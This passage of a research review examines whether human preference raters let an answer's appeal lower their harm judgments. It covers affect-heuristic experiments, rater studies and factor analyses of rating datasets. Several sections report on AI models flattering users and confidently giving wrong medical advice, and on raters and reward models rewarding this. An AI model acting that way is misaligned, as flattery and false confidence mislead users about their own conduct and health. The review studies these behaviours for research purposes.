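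One reason may be that the thinkers had more definite opinions. On scales from 1 to 11, they gave vaccination an average of 8.7 for benefit to humans and 4.4 for harm, while the other group gave it 7.4 and 6.8. The other group's averages for human benefit and harm were close to 7 for every technology. Careless answering could produce this pattern, because the survey asked 16 questions about each technology and a bored participant may keep clicking in the same part of the scale. If one person answers 6 to nearly everything and another answers 9, their ratings of harm and benefit will be positively correlated, whatever either one believes.

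These results make the inverse correlation a poor measure of how much someone relies on feelings. People will rate vaccines as low in risk and high in benefit whether they concluded this from reading a good deal about them or merely like the idea of them. Better evidence comes from changing what people believe about either risk or benefit and measuring whether their judgment of the other changes.

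### Writing about one quality and watching the other

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. The three texts a student read all made the same case, which was either that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. The students were told that the technologies had another side, which the texts would not cover.

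The text on the low risks of nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record, the federal inspectors at every plant and the lack of harm to anyone's health from the accident at Three Mile Island. It didn't mention any benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. If they had judged risk and benefit separately, the benefit rating should not have changed.

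Across the three technologies and four kinds of text, the average rating of the quality the text didn't mention moved in the predicted direction in ten of the twelve combinations. Individual students' ratings fit the prediction less consistently. In half of the 657 cases, the text shifted the rating it was aimed at in the intended direction; in the rest, that rating stayed the same or moved the wrong way. In the 331 cases where the text worked, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and stayed the same 31% of the time. In the 218 cases where the text didn't change the rating it was aimed at, the other rating usually stayed the same too, and predicted shifts (20%) were only slightly more common than opposite ones (15%).

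This is direct evidence of spillover, which neither a deliberate trade-off nor an instructed priority would predict. However, the nuclear power figures show a change in risk altering a judgment of benefit. The claim that raters let helpfulness override harm requires the reverse effect, in which a change in benefit alters a judgment of risk.

### Benefits move risk ratings less than risks move benefit ratings

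Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They published their plans in advance and used a statistical method that allows for each person rating three technologies. The effect appeared again, but not in all four conditions:

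| What the text argued | Rating of the unmentioned quality | Predicted change | Actual change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

The top row is the best evidence in this literature that perceived helpfulness lowers harm judgments. People read only about the advantages of a technology and then rated it as less risky. The effect is modest, though, because a drop of 0.62 would change which of two things seems riskier only if their ratings were less than 0.62 apart.

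The second row goes against the prediction. Texts that played down the benefits lowered people's benefit ratings considerably but didn't make the technologies seem riskier. There were signs of this in the original experiment, where the two exceptions were the low-benefit texts about nuclear power and food preservatives. The simple formula for a shared impression, stated harm = r − w(h − r), can't be right as it stands, because it implies that losing a point of helpfulness raises the stated harm by exactly as much as gaining a point lowers it.

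According to the replication's regression estimates, people who read that benefits were high ended up about 2.3 points higher on the benefit scale, relative to their starting points, than people who read that benefits were low. Their risk ratings differed by only about 0.5 points, a fifth as much. The risk texts separated people's risk ratings by about 2.8 points and their benefit ratings by about 1.8, nearly two-thirds as much. Relative to the change in the rating each text targeted, spillover from risk to benefit was therefore about three times as strong as spillover from benefit to risk, so weaker benefit texts alone don't explain the difference.

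The smaller effect may be slightly weaker than the table shows. Neither experiment included a group that rated everything twice without reading a text in between. If people tend to lower their risk ratings slightly the second time, some of the 0.62 is unrelated to benefits. Comparing readers of high-benefit texts with readers of low-benefit texts avoids this problem and gives about 0.5.

Efendic and colleagues offer some possible reasons for the asymmetry. Risks may provoke stronger feelings than benefits, so learning of a drawback such as low electricity output hardly changes how people feel. Or people may know that useless things are rarely very dangerous, and this knowledge could cancel out the effect of a worse impression.

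If preference raters behave in the same way, perceived helpfulness lowers harm ratings somewhat, but perceived harm lowers helpfulness ratings more. A rater who admires the detailed antidepressant plan might rate it as slightly less dangerous than it is. A rater who notices that the plan could cause withdrawal symptoms might find it much less helpful and choose the cautious answer, in which case harm would override helpfulness. The cautious answer would not seem more dangerous because it was less satisfying. These experiments therefore support a real but limited influence from a shared impression, and they suggest that it matters most when the rater has not clearly noticed the danger.

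### What else could link the two ratings

Neither experiment shows that feelings explain why a change in one rating leads to a change in the other. Showing this would at least require measuring how people felt about nuclear power after reading the text and testing whether those feelings accounted for the change in the other rating. Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their experiments rules out more deliberate reasoning. Efendic and colleagues say the same about the replication, and note that other researchers still often treat the inverse link between risk and benefit ratings as proof of the affect heuristic.

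The evidence on mood is inconclusive. In the American half of the replication, participants also rated how pleasant they felt, and the link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger among those in a better mood. Earlier work had found a stronger link among people in a bad mood. Few of the American participants felt bad, so the replication couldn't properly test the earlier finding.

People may still have been making "net" judgments, subtracting benefit from risk, which would also make a technology seem less risky to those who had read about its benefits. Efendic and colleagues found that the texts changed the second rating partly by changing the first, as net judgments would. But the results for the low-benefit texts count against net judgments, as they do against the affect heuristic. If people were making net judgments, they should have rated a technology as riskier after reading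 that its benefits were low.

People may also judge a risk by how easily they can recall examples of it. The high-risk text on nuclear power mentioned Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and readers reminded of those accidents might well think less of the technology altogether. This would help explain the asymmetry, because a text about nuclear power's small share of electricity doesn't bring accidents to mind. It is less clear why praising the benefits would lower the risk rating, unless thoughts of prosperity and plentiful electricity crowd out thoughts of accidents. According to *How do people judge risks* (2012), nobody had systematically tested this account against the affect heuristic before.

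Efendic and colleagues cite more recent work in which prompting people to recall cases affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did. The explanations based on recall and on feelings can also overlap, since the examples that come to mind most easily are often upsetting.

The wording of the questions could also explain why the two ratings oppose each other. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case they are answering the same question twice. "Harmful" and "helpful" are at least as loaded. A rater who takes "how harmful is this answer?" to mean "how bad is this answer?" may give a well-written answer a low harm rating even after noticing the danger in it.

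Some readers may have drawn a sensible conclusion about risk from the texts. The text on the benefits of nuclear power didn't discuss safety, but it mentioned that nuclear power already supplies a substantial share of American electricity. A reader could infer that such a widely used technology must have satisfied regulators, and lower the risk rating for that reason.

In all of these accounts, a perceived benefit can lower a risk rating, but the remedies differ. More specific questions would help if the wording is the cause, and examples of past harm would help if people judge by what they can recall. If feelings are the cause, a rater might need to judge the harm before seeing what makes the answer attractive.

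### From a hazard's name to a written answer

The students under time pressure saw only a name, such as "pesticides" or "chemical plants", so they had to rely on the knowledge and feelings they already had. A preference rater, by contrast, can read the whole answer. For example, a rater can judge the antidepressant plan's instruction to take no more tablets from tonight without having any general feeling about antidepressants.

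This difference probably reduces the influence of feelings. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, ran four studies that asked about general and specific risks and benefits of hazards ranging from investments to uses of stem cells. Participants' feelings about a hazard guided their general judgments but not their specific ones. A rater's liking for an answer should therefore have less effect on a specific question, such as "Could following this advice cause withdrawal symptoms?", than on a general one, such as "How harmful is this answer?"

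Expertise helped as well, but only with well-understood hazards. For newer ones, such as stem cell research, experts showed the same inverse link between risk and benefit as other people. A pharmacist should therefore be fairly safe from this error when judging the antidepressant plan, because the effects of stopping suddenly are well known, but an expert judging advice about a new, poorly understood technology might still make it.

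A written answer can also create feelings that a bare name can't, through a warm tone, neatly numbered steps, or an apparent understanding of the user's problem. The texts in the second experiment are closer to such an answer than the list of names is, since people read a paragraph before rating. But those texts described a technology from the outside, and the writers could discuss its benefits without discussing its risks, which is much harder to do with the antidepressant plan.

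Time pressure also has a different effect when there is text to read. A student with 5.2 seconds to judge "pesticides" had no text to read. A rater judging a long answer under a time limit may never reach the dangerous sentence, and would then give a low harm rating whether or not the answer was appealing.

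## Experiments on people rating the answers of language models

Several research teams have changed one feature of a model's answer, or of the rating task, and measured how people's judgments changed. These experiments are much closer to preference rating than the hazard studies are, because participants usually read a whole answer before judging it. Their main drawback is that they measured accuracy, quality or trust, and almost none had participants rate how harmful an answer was.

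### Assertive answers and missed errors

The closest analogue to spillover onto harm judgments is an experiment on factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models one of four hidden style instructions: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", sound cautious and uncertain, use very complex language, or use very simple language. A fifth batch of answers had no style instruction.

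One group of raters scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked the errors it contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. A model told to sound confident may actually make more mistakes, so the researchers also carefully checked about 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: raters | Request misrepresented: researchers |
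|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, raters reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but about one for every eleven the researchers found in assertive answers.

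The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. They also knew what they were testing and could see how assertive each answer was. But the argument only requires that errors didn't fall by two-thirds between the cautious and the assertive answers, as the raters' reports of errors did.

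Complex language had less effect. Raters reported factual errors in 4% to 5% of answers whether the language was simple, normal or complex, though the researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones.

This resembles spillover onto harm because people reported less of a fault when an attractive feature became stronger, even though the fault hadn't shrunk. The two faults can also coincide, as in the antidepressant plan, which is dangerous because it confidently gives bad advice. A rater who trusts assertive text is more likely to accept that advice. However, assertiveness isn't the same as helpfulness, even though assertive answers tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues also didn't collect harm ratings in this experiment. They dropped the question after an earlier experiment in which less than 1% of answers were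 harmful.

Raters may not have noticed the harm, which would explain the result at least as well as a shared impression would. The instructions told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read a request and two answers and look for seven kinds of error in each answer. A confident tone may have persuaded raters that there was nothing to look up, whether or not they liked the answer.

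The earlier experiment gives better evidence that a rater's overall impression of an answer affects separate judgments about it. Raters checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and the researchers sometimes included an answer that the same model had written for a different request. These misplaced answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of an answer and let it influence each separate check.

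Raters may have had good reason to report the extra factual errors. If someone asks for a description of a toaster and gets one of a kettle, a rater could reasonably say that the facts about the toaster are wrong. That doesn't explain why the description of the kettle would seem to contradict itself. Still, this is a case of a bad impression leading raters to see more faults, while the claim about helpfulness is that a good impression leads them to overlook faults. Efendic and colleagues' results suggest that the two effects needn't be equally strong.

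Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score on a five-point scale. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points, a factual error by 0.35, and misrepresenting the request by 0.21. Raters therefore penalized an unhelpful refusal almost three times as heavily as a factual error. The estimated effect of harm was zero, but harmful answers were too rare for that estimate to be meaningful.

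Raters who checked an answer for errors before scoring it overall gave scores that followed those errors more closely than did raters who gave only an overall score. Raters asked to judge harm first may likewise give it more weight in their overall choice.

### Advice that flatters the user

In some experiments, the attractive answer also served people worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them. In two experiments, Americans imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had described on an online forum, where members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either sided with them or said they were at fault. In a third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or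 the other.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the answer took their side. People rated trust from 0 to 7 and answered the other questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
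| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. They did not rate how harmful the advice was, and each person saw only one kind of advice, so nobody chose between a flattering answer and a critical one.

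Moral trust is the closest thing to a harm rating here. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists the components of moral trust, which include whether the adviser is truthful, considerate and full of goodwill. A deliberate trade-off is an unlikely explanation, because a person who saw that the advice was bad for them but enjoyed it anyway would have little reason to think the adviser more truthful. A single overall impression affecting all the ratings would fit, since people who enjoyed the answer thought better of its source in every respect.

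Persuasion would fit as well. If an answer convinces someone that they did nothing wrong, they will see no harm in being told so. The answer itself then keeps them from noticing the harm. The antidepressant plan could do the same by assuring the patient that most people stop overnight without trouble.

The difference in quality ratings may also be partly due to the responses used for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. In the live chats, they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people may have rated it lower for scolding them.

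Flattery seems to have much less effect when it doesn't change the content of an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They used a language model to write two versions of each answer, one more flattering than the other. Three people compared each pair, and the majority picked the more flattering version only about half the time, while AI evaluators picked it about 75% to 85% of the time. The human raters gave only an overall choice, and they had not written the questions, so the compliments were not addressed to them. Users who are praised directly may be more easily swayed than hired raters.

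### Wrong medical advice

Studies disagree about how well people detect wrong medical advice, such as the antidepressant plan. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot to 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. The exchanges were about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate.

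Participants rated their trust in the inaccurate advice two points lower on a seven-point scale. Across the five inaccurate answers, participants rejected the claim that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgments, accepted it in 23% and were neutral in the rest. Some errors were much easier to catch than others. 11% of participants accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, while 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

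Unlike in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, tone made little difference, possibly because participants found the chatbot confident even when it used tentative wording. The design also couldn't isolate the effect of tone, because the 15 exchanges didn't cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, and everyone saw them in the same order. The questions covered accuracy, confidence, willingness to follow the advice and whether to seek a second opinion, but not harm.

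Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) were far worse at spotting errors. They judged answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, and on average rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. That gap is less than a fifth of the usual spread between ratings. After the researchers told participants which answers were wrong, trust in those answers fell by an average of 1.42 points, while trust in the correct ones rose by 0.45.

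This experiment tests the effect of pointing out a problem to raters, in this case inaccuracy. The large drop suggests that most participants hadn't noticed the errors. But telling raters that an answer is wrong is much blunter than giving them a note about withdrawal symptoms, which leaves them to decide how much the danger matters.

Professional knowledge doesn't always prevent such mistakes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers (ASHAs) on scenarios with little ambiguity. They followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct answers but also 58.7% of the incorrect ones. With one version, called Health-Dept-Bot, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones. The workers evidently knew enough to reject most of the bad advice, but whether they used that knowledge depended on how the chatbot framed its advice.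 This study, too, measured whether people followed the advice, not how harmful they thought it was. In preference rating, hiring a pharmacist to judge the antidepressant plan may therefore not be enough if the task doesn't prompt the pharmacist to check it.

### What raters believe about the model

Raters may also prefer a risky option because they think the model can handle it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos to help improve the car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

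People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious videos than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw crashes was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing. The analysis covered 138 of the original 259 participants. It left out many who failed attention checks and counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

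Here the raters had to choose between a benefit (saving time) and a risk. Their choices changed as we would expect if they were deliberately weighing the two, since speed is more dangerous with a worse driver. But watching a crash is also unpleasant, and that could have made the raters dislike every video of fast driving. A risk rating for each video might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Dandekar and colleagues collected only preferences.

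A rater of written answers could reason similarly. They might accept the antidepressant plan if they expect the finished assistant to ask about symptoms the next day, but not if they expect it to repeat the plan to anyone who asks. Raters can therefore make the same overall choice while holding different beliefs about what happens after the answer ends.

### Why raters' own explanations don't settle it

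*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to distrust raters' explanations of their choices, even though asking for them would be the simplest way to find out whether a rater noticed a harm and accepted it. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and many justified the answer they had rejected. One praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet.

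The original choices could still have been meaningful. The swap came after participants had chosen, with no side-by-side comparison to remind them of their choice, and some explanations still drew on the answer the person had actually chosen. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swap. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People might object more readily if they were told they had chosen a dangerous answer, but Wu didn't test this or ask for harm ratings. The result adds to Nisbett and Wilson's finding that students couldn't tell what had shaped their ratings of a lecturer.

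Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10% at random lowered the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the reversed pairs had the smallest score gaps than when they had the largest. If raters misjudge harm mainly when a helpful answer and a safe one are nearly tied, a fairly small number of mistakes could matter a good deal.

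Whether people read or hear an answer can change what they value in it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of the same answers as text and as audio. Listeners were less sensitive than readers to an answer's length, and explained their preferences more by what suited the user than by the depth of the content. The experiment measured preferences, not harm, but it shows that the influence of a feature such as length may depend on the task.

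### Time limits, haste and fatigue

Studies of preference rating have no close equivalent to the time limit that Finucane and colleagues imposed. Researchers have mostly recorded how long raters take without limiting their time, so slow and fast raters may differ in other ways too.

In *Cascading Biases*, the most detailed study of haste, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 online workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They recorded how long each worker took and looked for other signs of low effort, such as copying the passage word for word or basing the question on its first or last sentence. These signs were linked to workers' results on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball question. Questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts were easier for a model to answer without reading all the material. Models trained on those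 questions also did worse on other people's questions.

Preference raters can also take shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its opening lines or layout, and the reward model would then learn to score answers by those features. But this extrapolates from writing tasks to rating tasks. Malaviya and colleagues also looked for conditions that lead people to take shortcuts, including difficult passages and fatigue, but found no simple predictor.

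*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a task closer to rating, in which people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Errors evidently didn't slow them down, since they spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). People who took longer overall missed fewer errors, but they also changed more suggestions that had been right. If harm judgments work the same way, extra time would lead raters to report more real harms but also some that don't exist.

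Raters work at very different speeds even without a deadline. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The slowest typically took about seven minutes per pair, and the fastest typically took 108 seconds. Reading both stories in 108 seconds would require a speed of 500 words a minute and leave no time for the ratings.

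Some evidence suggests that people also become less careful over a long job. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end, mainly because of two of the three people. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. Fatigue could explain this, but a study of three people labelling sentiment is weak evidence about thousands of people comparing answers.

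*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why raters' fatigue or stress might matter even in a very large dataset. The effects tend to average out if they push raters' choices in random directions, but not if the same working conditions push many raters in the same direction. For example, suppose that fresh raters choose the antidepressant plan 70% of the time, tired raters choose it 78% of the time, and each group supplies half the data. The combined rate is 74%, which raises the plan's score advantage from 0.85 with fresh raters alone to 1.05, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't correct the increase. The paper presents this effect as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data from raters.

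### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary helpfulness, harm and rating time for the same answers. Searches for studies of time limits, fatigue and halo effects in preference rating found no such experiment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes one part of such a test, since its reviewers scored each answer's safety from 0 to 3 and also ranked the answers by helpfulness. But they compared the output of different models, so the answers differed in many ways at once.

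Such an experiment could use the antidepressant request. Researchers could write two answers that tell the patient to stop tonight and two that tell the patient to taper, and include useful tips on sleep in one answer of each pair. Half the raters would have a time limit. If the tips lowered the harm rating of the advice to stop tonight, and lowered it further under time pressure, this would suggest a shared impression, but the tips might also have distracted hurried raters from the dangerous instruction. To find out, the researchers could ask each rater afterwards what the answer had told the patient to do about the tablets. If raters who correctly recalled "stop tonight" still gave lower harm ratings when the answer included the tips, missing the instruction couldn't be the reason.

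## What several ratings of the same answer reveal

Researchers who can't vary helpfulness and harm separately can still compare one person's ratings of the same answer. If raters form a single impression and record it several times, their helpfulness and safety ratings will nearly always favour the same answer. If they judge each quality on its own, an answer will sometimes win on helpfulness and lose on safety.

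### One hidden score behind several ratings

Factor analysis is a statistical method for checking whether a few hidden scores could account for many ratings. Psychologists first used it on mental tests, after noticing that people who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others. The method starts from the correlation between every pair of ratings and finds the hidden score that best predicts all the ratings. Researchers then report how much of the variation (the variance) in the ratings this score explains.

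Suppose raters judge five qualities. If the five ratings are unrelated, a single score can do no better than match one of them, which is 20% of the variance. If the ratings are copies of one another, a single score explains 100%. In the simplest version of the method, when every pair of ratings has the same correlation *c*:

share of variance explained = (1 + 4c) / 5

A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 60%, and a correlation of 0.75 gives 80%.

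The result also depends on which ratings go into the analysis. If one of the five is an overall verdict that raters reach by averaging the other four, the hidden score explains 40% of the variance even when those four are unrelated to one another, because the verdict contains a part of each. The hidden score may be how much the rater liked the answer or how good the answer was, and a high share of explained variance doesn't distinguish between the two.

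### Five ratings that mostly agree

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* applies this method to a large set of votes collected up to June 2026. Prolific sells access to paid participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are worth having. In its HUMAINE project, people in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models at once about a topic they choose, sending both the same messages. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes an earlier run, in which a typical session took about 15 minutes.

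After the conversation, each person picks the better model, or calls a tie, on task performance, communication style, fluidity (how smoothly the model follows the conversation) and "trust, ethics and safety". They also pick an overall winner. The June data include 50,769 votes with an overall winner, covering 51 models.

A single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings, roughly what we would expect if a typical pair of ratings correlated at 0.56. Prolific concludes that people mostly record one overall sense of which model they preferred, and calls this a halo effect. The ratings were related to each other in almost the same way across countries, age groups and ethnic groups, so the result doesn't come from one unusual group of raters. But the overall choice is one of the five ratings, so the 65% should be compared with a baseline of 40% rather than 20%.

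Prolific offers a second argument that the ratings reflect a single impression. It tried to predict people's overall choices from features of the conversations, such as length, structure and flattery, and never got more than about 66% right. It thinks the match with the 65% is probably not a coincidence. This is weak evidence, because the 65% measures how closely the five ratings go together, while the 66% measures how often a prediction is correct, when guessing would be correct half the time. Even if raters recorded the same impression five times, a program might predict it well or badly.

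The number of ties on trust counts against a strong halo. In the earlier run, people rated the two models as tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but as tied overall in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they preferred one model overall and still rated the two equal on trust. If liking a model made people trust it much more, this should have been rare. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little basis for judging. A weaker halo remains possible, since people may still choose "tie" when they trust one model only slightly more.

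Rankings based on many people's average ratings also differed somewhat between qualities. For example, Magistral Medium ranked second of 28 models on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust.

The trust rating, however, combines safety with reliability, transparency and ethical conduct, so it does not measure harm alone. A rater comparing the two antidepressant answers might find A more transparent, because it spells out what will happen each day, and B safer, and then call a tie. The tie would not show that the rater had seen the danger.

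### When a rating contradicts the overall choice

Prolific also sorted 48,864 of the votes by how the four separate ratings related to the overall choice. It asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use the winning model again.

| Pattern | Share of votes | Ratings of the four qualities | Would use the winner again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | None contradicts the choice, and at most one is a tie | 4.52 |
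| Focus | 41% | Some support the choice and the rest are ties | 4.40 |
| Flip | 17% | At least one contradicts the choice | 4.27 |

The 17% amounts to about 8,300 votes in which a person rated the losing model better on something, so these raters can't have simply copied their overall verdict to every quality. The focus votes are further evidence of this, because people who did that would not have called so many ties. A sweep can include one tie, and since people tie most often on trust, many sweeps probably included a tie on trust.

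Prolific describes a flip as a conscious trade-off, but the ratings can't establish that, because careless clicking would also produce contradictions. If two ratings each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.56, and raters can't call ties, the ratings will favour different models about 31% of the time. Ties lower that figure, but a single impression recorded with some random error could still easily produce flips in 17% of votes.

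The topics of the flips are better evidence that some are deliberate. Flips on trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, where people have more reason to care whether advice is sound. Random clicks should be spread more evenly. People also repeated their own pattern about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, even with different models and topics. This is weaker evidence, because a careless rater may be careless every time.

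So the contradicting votes rule out the strongest version of the single-signal claim, that raters have only one impression to report. They don't rule out a shared impression that influences several ratings without fully determining them. In the example with w = 0.5, the rater chose the antidepressant plan and still rated it more harmful over a wide range of helpfulness, even though liking the plan had lowered the harm rating. That vote would count as a contradiction. The 17% also includes contradictions on any of the four qualities, so the share of people who knowingly chose the model they trusted less is probably much smaller.

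### Flattery and substance

Prolific had a language model score the conversations for features such as flattery, length and whether the user achieved their goal, to find out what wins votes. The table gives the odds ratio for an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature. A ratio above 1 means that the model with more of the feature tended to win. The last column adjusts for the two models' overall strength.

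| Feature | All votes | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 means that the more flattering model wins about 53% of otherwise even contests. For the model that better achieves the user's goal, the adjusted figure is 56%. The more effective answer won without the help of length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective but longer or more flattering answer won. Better-calibrated answers, whose confidence matched the evidence, did slightly worse than others (odds ratio 0.91), which is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters favour assertive answers.

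The raters therefore rewarded substance more than flattery, but this gives little reassurance about harm, because the antidepressant plan does what the user asked and a scorer could easily count its win as one for substance. Flattery and goal achievement were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), so the raters who rewarded flattery were not simply rewarding useful answers that happened to be pleasant. A reward model trained on all the votes together would also learn the larger effect of flattery, 1.33, which arises partly because some weak models are also sycophantic.

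### The same correlation from two causes

A common factor would also appear if better models really were better at everything. HUMAINE's design reduces this problem a little, because its algorithm favours pairs of models where the winner is hard to predict. But two evenly matched models can still give one good answer and one bad answer to a particular question.

An invented example shows why we can't tell from the ratings alone whether perceived helpfulness overrides harm judgments. Raters score four answers about medicines for helpfulness and harm, from 0 to 10. A pharmacist then scores the actual harm of each answer. The last two columns give the pharmacist's scores in two different cases.

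| Answer | Helpfulness rating | Harm rating | Actual harm if the link is real | Actual harm if a halo creates the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The raters' helpfulness and harm ratings do not change between the two cases, so their correlation is −0.71 in both. If the link is real, the pharmacist agrees with every harm rating. If a halo effect creates it, actual harm is uncorrelated with helpfulness, and the harm rating is 3 points too high for the least helpful answer, 1 point too high for the next, 1 point too low for the third and 3 points too low for the most helpful.

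The average harm rating and the average actual harm are both 5, so a developer who only checked whether raters were too lenient overall would find nothing wrong. But the halo makes raters call answer 4 much less harmful than answer 1, when answer 4 is actually more harmful.

The extra measurement works only if the answer's appeal doesn't affect the pharmacist too. Researchers could show the pharmacist the medical instructions without the friendly introduction or the tips on sleep. Even then, raters could show the same pattern of errors because they missed the danger, if dangers are harder to spot in long, detailed answers. Pointing out the danger to raters would help show whether they missed it or let the answer's helpfulness override it.

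Raters' random errors offer another clue when there is no expert score. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. The table shows how strongly each of the other four correlated with helpfulness and how well raters agreed on it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.79.

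| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

If an impression affected every rating equally, the figures in the last two rows would be higher. But complexity and verbosity describe an answer without praising or criticising it, so a rater who likes an answer has no obvious reason to change those ratings. Coherence is also a poor test, because nearly all the answers scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation to correlate with other ratings.

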